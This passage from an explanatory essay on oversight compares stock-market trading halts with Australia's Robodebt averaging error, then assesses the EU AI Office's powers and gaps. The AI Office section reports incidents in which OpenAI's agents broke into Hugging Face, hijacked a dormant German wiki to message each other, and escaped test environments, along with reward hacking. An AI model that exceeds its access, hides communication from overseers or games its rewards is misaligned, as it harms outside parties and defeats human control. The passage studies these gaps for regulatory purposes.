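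The 1997 halt also shows how a bound can go out of date. The exchanges had set the triggers in points instead of percentages, so as share prices rose, each point became a smaller percentage of the market's value. By that October the first trigger was only a 4.5% fall, which the market had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to percentages the next year. They have changed the triggers several times since 1988, and the 2012 version was still officially a pilot when the New York Stock Exchange proposed making it permanent, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021) records.

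### Robodebt's averaging error

Australia pays most working-age benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds annual income figures. Robodebt compared these with the fortnightly earnings, and if the recipient did not supply other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the period of employment in the tax records, which was often the whole year.

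Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing in the other 13. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, to simplify the real rules, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 in that fortnight. The person correctly claims A$500 a fortnight after losing the job.

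| Second half of the year | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$400 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

The person owes nothing but appears to owe A$5,200. Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady income but wrong for many people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year. The scheme lacked observability in the most basic sense, because 26 separate amounts can't be recovered from one annual total, even with more computing power.

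Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch mainly as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court's figures, the government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

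Officials were warned before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the law did not allow debts based on averaging. From March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. An appeal would have led to a public decision, but the government did not appeal and kept using the method. In 2018 an outside law firm also gave unfavourable draft advice, and the department never had it finalised. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, when it was about to concede a case in the Federal Court.

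In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that ministers and senior officials had failed to make sure it was lawful. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

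### Why speed helped in one case and hurt in the other

| | Trading halts | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Essential variable | Size of a price fall | Benefits paid beyond what the law allows |
| Sensor | Index, updated every second | Annual income, spread evenly |
| Delay before action | Seconds, or about a minute for futures | Often years after the payment |
| Means of action | Short stop for everyone | Debt notice to one person |
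| Correction of errors | Halt ends by itself, and exchanges can cancel bad trades | Recipient has to find old records |
| Appeal | Exchanges review disputed trades under published rules | Tribunal could cancel one debt but not the method |

A price fall can worsen sharply within minutes, as it did in the 2010 crash, so a slow response would be useless. An overpayment from three years ago does not grow in the same way. Acting quickly on old payments let the government raise more debts per week but gave it little protection.

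The two systems also needed different amounts of information. A halt, like the stop button for the purchasing agents, works whatever the cause, and the exchange doesn't have to know the right price. Robodebt needed a correct figure for each person's income in each fortnight. It responded consistently to the figures it had, which is all that the good regulator theorem requires of a "model", but those figures were wrong.

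The number of wrongful actions before a correction equals the rate of action, times the share that are wrong, times the time it takes to fix the rule. Suppose every review leads to a debt, 30% of debts are wrong, and the fix takes a year. An agency would wrong 6,000 people if it did 20,000 reviews a year, and 312,000 if it did 20,000 a week. To keep the number at 6,000 at the weekly rate, it would have to find and fix the error within a week.

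Exchanges kept poor rules for years too, including the point triggers of 1997. They could tolerate these rules because a mistaken halt delayed traders by minutes or hours, whereas a mistaken welfare debt followed people for years. An AI overseer can likewise automate a short pause on weak evidence, but closing a customer's account or reporting an employee to the police needs much better evidence and a person's judgement.

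*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes a more careful approach to welfare software. Amsterdam built a model to flag benefit applications that needed closer investigation, left the decisions to staff, and adjusted the model after tests showed bias against migrants and men. In a live pilot, the model flagged more applicants than caseworkers did but was no better at finding real problems, and it was now biased against Dutch nationals and women. The city dropped it. The oversight worked because officials compared the model with existing practice on a small scale and were willing to stop.

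### Appeals as feedback

An appeal provides information that the original sensor missed. A person who lost a job in June knows that their income stopped, but the annual tax record does not show it. A successful appeal should therefore correct the rule as well as the case. Under Robodebt, tribunal rulings cancelled individual debts, but the software kept producing more of the same kind.

Appeals also give a poor estimate of how often a system is wrong, because most people never appeal. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 debts are wrong, 5% of the people with wrong debts appeal, and all of them win. The agency sees 150 reversals and may conclude that its error rate is 1.5%, when the true rate is 30%. If it checked 200 of the unchallenged debts at random, it would find about 58 wrong.

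Naked Capitalism's *Algorithmic Regulation, “Code is Law,” and the Case of Ferguson* (2014) is partly right to argue that nobody can appeal against closed software because they can't see the code to find the bugs. O'Reilly himself wanted the data behind such decisions to be auditable, and the Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. But a worker can prove a debt wrong with payslips and no knowledge of the code. Robodebt's error was simple enough to explain in a sentence, and lawyers did explain it, but no official had to act on the explanation.

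Markets show why the rules for appeals need to be clear beforehand. After the 2010 crash, many firms told regulators that they could not predict which trades the exchanges would cancel. A firm that had bought at a very low price and sold again could face a large loss if only one of the two trades was cancelled. This uncertainty gave firms another reason to stop trading when buyers were most needed. The SEC then worked with the exchanges on more objective standards for cancelling trades.

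An AI oversight body could give its appeals a similar automatic effect. For example, if independent reviewers reversed three decisions for the same reason, the software would stop making decisions of that kind until a named official had examined the rule and published the result. With a limit like that, Carney's rulings could have suspended averaging in 2017, more than two years before the government gave it up.

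## Work through a real case: the European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, so there is some evidence of how it starts a case but none of how it finishes one.

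### Risks without common limits

The Office's duties come from the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks, including hacking, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, loss of human control over models, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

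The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter defines its own levels of risk, decides which it will accept, and reports to the Office on each new model. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed.

| Part of the loop | Entry for the AI Office | Main weakness |
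|---|---|---|
| Essential variables | Large-scale harms of the kinds listed above | No common numerical limits |
| Sensor | Company reports, requests for information, evaluations, complaints | Companies produce most of the data |
| Decision rule | Legal tests such as "serious and substantiated concern" | Much depends on judgement |
| Means of action | Mitigation, market restrictions, fines | Designed mainly for models on the market |
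| Check on the result | Further requests or a new evaluation | Untested |

Two companies could set different limits on a model's hacking ability, and each could stay within its own. This arrangement is defensible because nobody knows how to measure the risk of losing control on a common scale, and a limit fixed in 2024 might have been useless by 2026. The Office could still publish the measure and limit it holds each company to, so that outsiders could challenge them.

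### Forty safety staff

Before the enforcement powers took effect, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to use them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that the Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

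The number of companies they oversee is less clear. In August the Office asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It contacted only companies that had not published a training-data summary or had ignored informal questions, so the total is probably higher. The number of models with systemic risk matters more for the safety unit, but the copyright requests do not show how many there are.

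The workload can be estimated roughly from an earlier example, in which an overseer needed eight teams to evaluate every new model from five laboratories. Forty people could form eight teams of five, so the safety unit could just keep up if all of them only tested models. But somebody also has to read company reports and deal with incidents, and a sixth laboratory would put the unit behind.

The Office's funding is even harder to judge. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, calls on the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, but doesn't specify an amount. We can't tell from a headcount whether the Office can match laboratories' salaries or pay for the computing power that large tests need.

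The Office draws on outside expertise. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, and the Office can appoint such experts to evaluate models. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford and help from the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, most of the panel's experts work in academia, so they probably add more knowledge than working hours.

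The Office also reduces its workload. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the first safety requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. This is a sensible use of 40 people, provided the contact produces evidence as good as a formal answer.

### What the Office can see

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code, as published in 2025, sets deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health or property. OpenAI found the link between its agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face on 20 July, so if the five-day limit applied, it had until 25 July to report the intrusion.

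Outsiders can't check whether companies meet these deadlines. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. OpenAI also filed a report on a separate case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the wiki report but would not say when OpenAI filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission could publish filing dates without revealing how a model works.

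The Office can also gather evidence itself. Article 91 of the Act lets it request documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can evaluate a model only if the company's information is insufficient to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, and it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

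The July amendment gave the Office stronger powers to inspect AI systems, but not models. A chatbot is a system, and the model is the part that produces its answers. If one company makes both, officials can generally enter its premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The articles on models give them no comparable right, and such a right would not apply in California. The Office therefore can't send an inspector to watch a training run there, whereas METR's team at Anthropic might watch one.

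Several civil society groups think this leaves the Office too dependent on what companies choose to tell it. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

Virkkunen told the member of parliament that, from August, companies would have to supply information and, where necessary, access to models. The Office has also opened channels that bypass management: a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, a complaint tool, and a route for businesses that build on other companies' models. These could reveal problems that nobody at the Office thought to ask about. The Office keeps the reports confidential, which protects whistleblowers but makes it hard for outsiders to judge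 how well the channels work.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on "qualified alerts" from the Scientific Panel during that year. But the Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026, so this planned source of warnings was missing for ten of the twelve months. An earlier start might not have helped with OpenAI's agents, since the panel could not see inside the company's test environment.

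### Which powers the Office has used

On 4 December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported this two days later in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* and gave no sign that the Commission had gone further.

| Power over general-purpose models | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
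|---|---|
| Request documents and information | Yes, since 24 August |
| Evaluate a model | None |
| Require measures to reduce a risk | None |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Make a company's own commitments binding | None |
| Fine a company | None |

The first requests asked how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to be prepared. If a company does not answer, the Office can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

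The maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, which might still be less than it would lose by delaying an important model.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine. The Commission can also require measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". That condition protects companies from hasty orders, but it also prevents the Office from going straight from an alarming incident report to an order to fix the problem.

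These powers would have done little to stop the agents at OpenAI in July. The main model involved was not on sale, so withdrawing it from the market would have changed nothing. Article 93 also contains no express power to halt a test or training run. The Office has indirect influence because OpenAI wants to keep selling its other models in Europe. This influence may persuade a company to improve its safeguards, but only over several months.

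Supporters of the Office could reply that companies may answer questions and improve their safeguards because they know a fine could follow, even if the Office never imposes one. Article 93 also allows the Commission to accept a company's commitments and make them binding, which would probably be quicker than fighting over a penalty. Four months is too short to tell whether the Office is using its strongest powers as a credible threat or avoiding them. The Swiss bank supervisor's nine reprimands of Credit Suisse show what avoidance can look like after a decade.

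The Office might have a reason to avoid restricting AI, because it promotes the technology as well as policing it. When its Advisory Forum met in November, the Office reported on both its enforcement and its innovation work. Staff who work with developers may understand the technology better, but they may also be less willing to restrict it. The public record is too short to show whether this dual role has affected any decision.

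### From disclosure to planned investigations

The Office's response to the agent incidents has so far taken these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 2 August | The Office's enforcement powers begin | 12 |
| 10 August | Detailed rules on evaluations and fines take effect | 20 |
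| 24 August | The Office sends its first formal requests to developers | 34 |
| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control, and the press reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 80 |
| 24 November | Uuk's newsletter carries a report of further questions to both companies | 126 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may open in December or January | 136 |

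It is unclear when the two companies first received formal questions about the incidents. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the August requests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) appeared on 9 October, and Stanciuc also dates the requests to October. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents before the formal requests, but that the Office judged them insufficient.

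The Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in the EU and what the companies had changed since. It raised reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The questions were useful, but they came about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time a developer that finishes a model every 60 days would have produced two more.

In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, a July speech, Virkkunen said the Commission's response to advanced AI's hacking abilities "has been immediate". She was describing talks with governments, AI providers and industry, not formal enforcement. A better defence of the Office is that it had no enforcement powers when OpenAI disclosed the incident, and that the rules it needed for evaluations and fines, the European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings*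 (2026), came into force only on 10 August. It sent its first requests two weeks later.

A case that may end in a large fine also has to move slowly enough to be fair. The company can see the file and reply to preliminary findings, and a court might overturn a rushed decision. These reasons don't justify delaying an evaluation, which the Office could start without deciding whether anyone broke the law. The Office may have sought access to a model without announcing it. If it did not, it was still relying on the companies' own accounts 136 days after the disclosure.

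### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

The planned investigations may depend on an exemption in Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and some lawyers think it does not.

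In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story*, Küsters (2026), of the think tank CEP, argues that the duty to report serious incidents does not cover this one. The duty applies to providers of models already on the market, but this model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting such a case to the AI Office. He calls the gap structural because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

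But more than one model was involved. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so its provider had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. An exemption for testing before release does not obviously cover a test of a released model.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg also argued that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act's wording gives this some support, since Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. A company could reply that this covers only the development of models it later sells, because Article 2(8) would otherwise have little effect.

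The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions" either. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes by accident and breaks into a real company does not fit that definition well.

The Office therefore seems to have a fairly strong case where a released model was involved and a weaker one where only unreleased models were involved. It is unclear from public accounts how much of the intrusion GPT-5.6 Sol carried out, and the same question arises for each of Anthropic's incidents. If the dispute reaches the EU's Court of Justice, an answer could take years.

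If the exemption does apply, the Office may be unable to tell a company with secure tests from one whose agents keep escaping, because neither would have to report anything. Küsters suggests clarifying the reporting duty in the Code or official guidance, or creating a dedicated mechanism. He notes that air accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

Some exemption makes sense because developers need to test dangerous abilities before release, and they might test less if every experiment brought legal duties. A narrow duty to report any test in which an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's system would mostly avoid this problem, because it would apply only after a test had already affected an outsider.

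### The separate duty of human oversight

The Act's rule on human oversight, Article 14, covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in recruitment or credit scoring, but not general-purpose models as such. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, interpret their output and override it. Overseers must also be aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, and be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

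That last phrase addresses the problem in the earlier database example, where stopping agents halfway through a job leaves a mess. The article does not specify how quickly a person must be able to notice a problem or stop the system, so a company could satisfy the wording with a button that works too late. Giving people the means to intervene also does not ensure that they will, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands showed.

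Article 14 does not yet apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, and papers written before July may still give it, but the July amendment postponed the rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 14* lists the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that already have EU safety rules (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

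The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies would have had to comply before anyone had told them in detail how. That is a fair reason to postpone the rules, but 16 months is a long time for this technology.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, Article 14 will apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A company could start selling a recruitment system without a stop button in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers afterwards. Because AI products change often, the effect of this exception will depend largely on whether regulators treat replacing the underlying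 model as a significant change.
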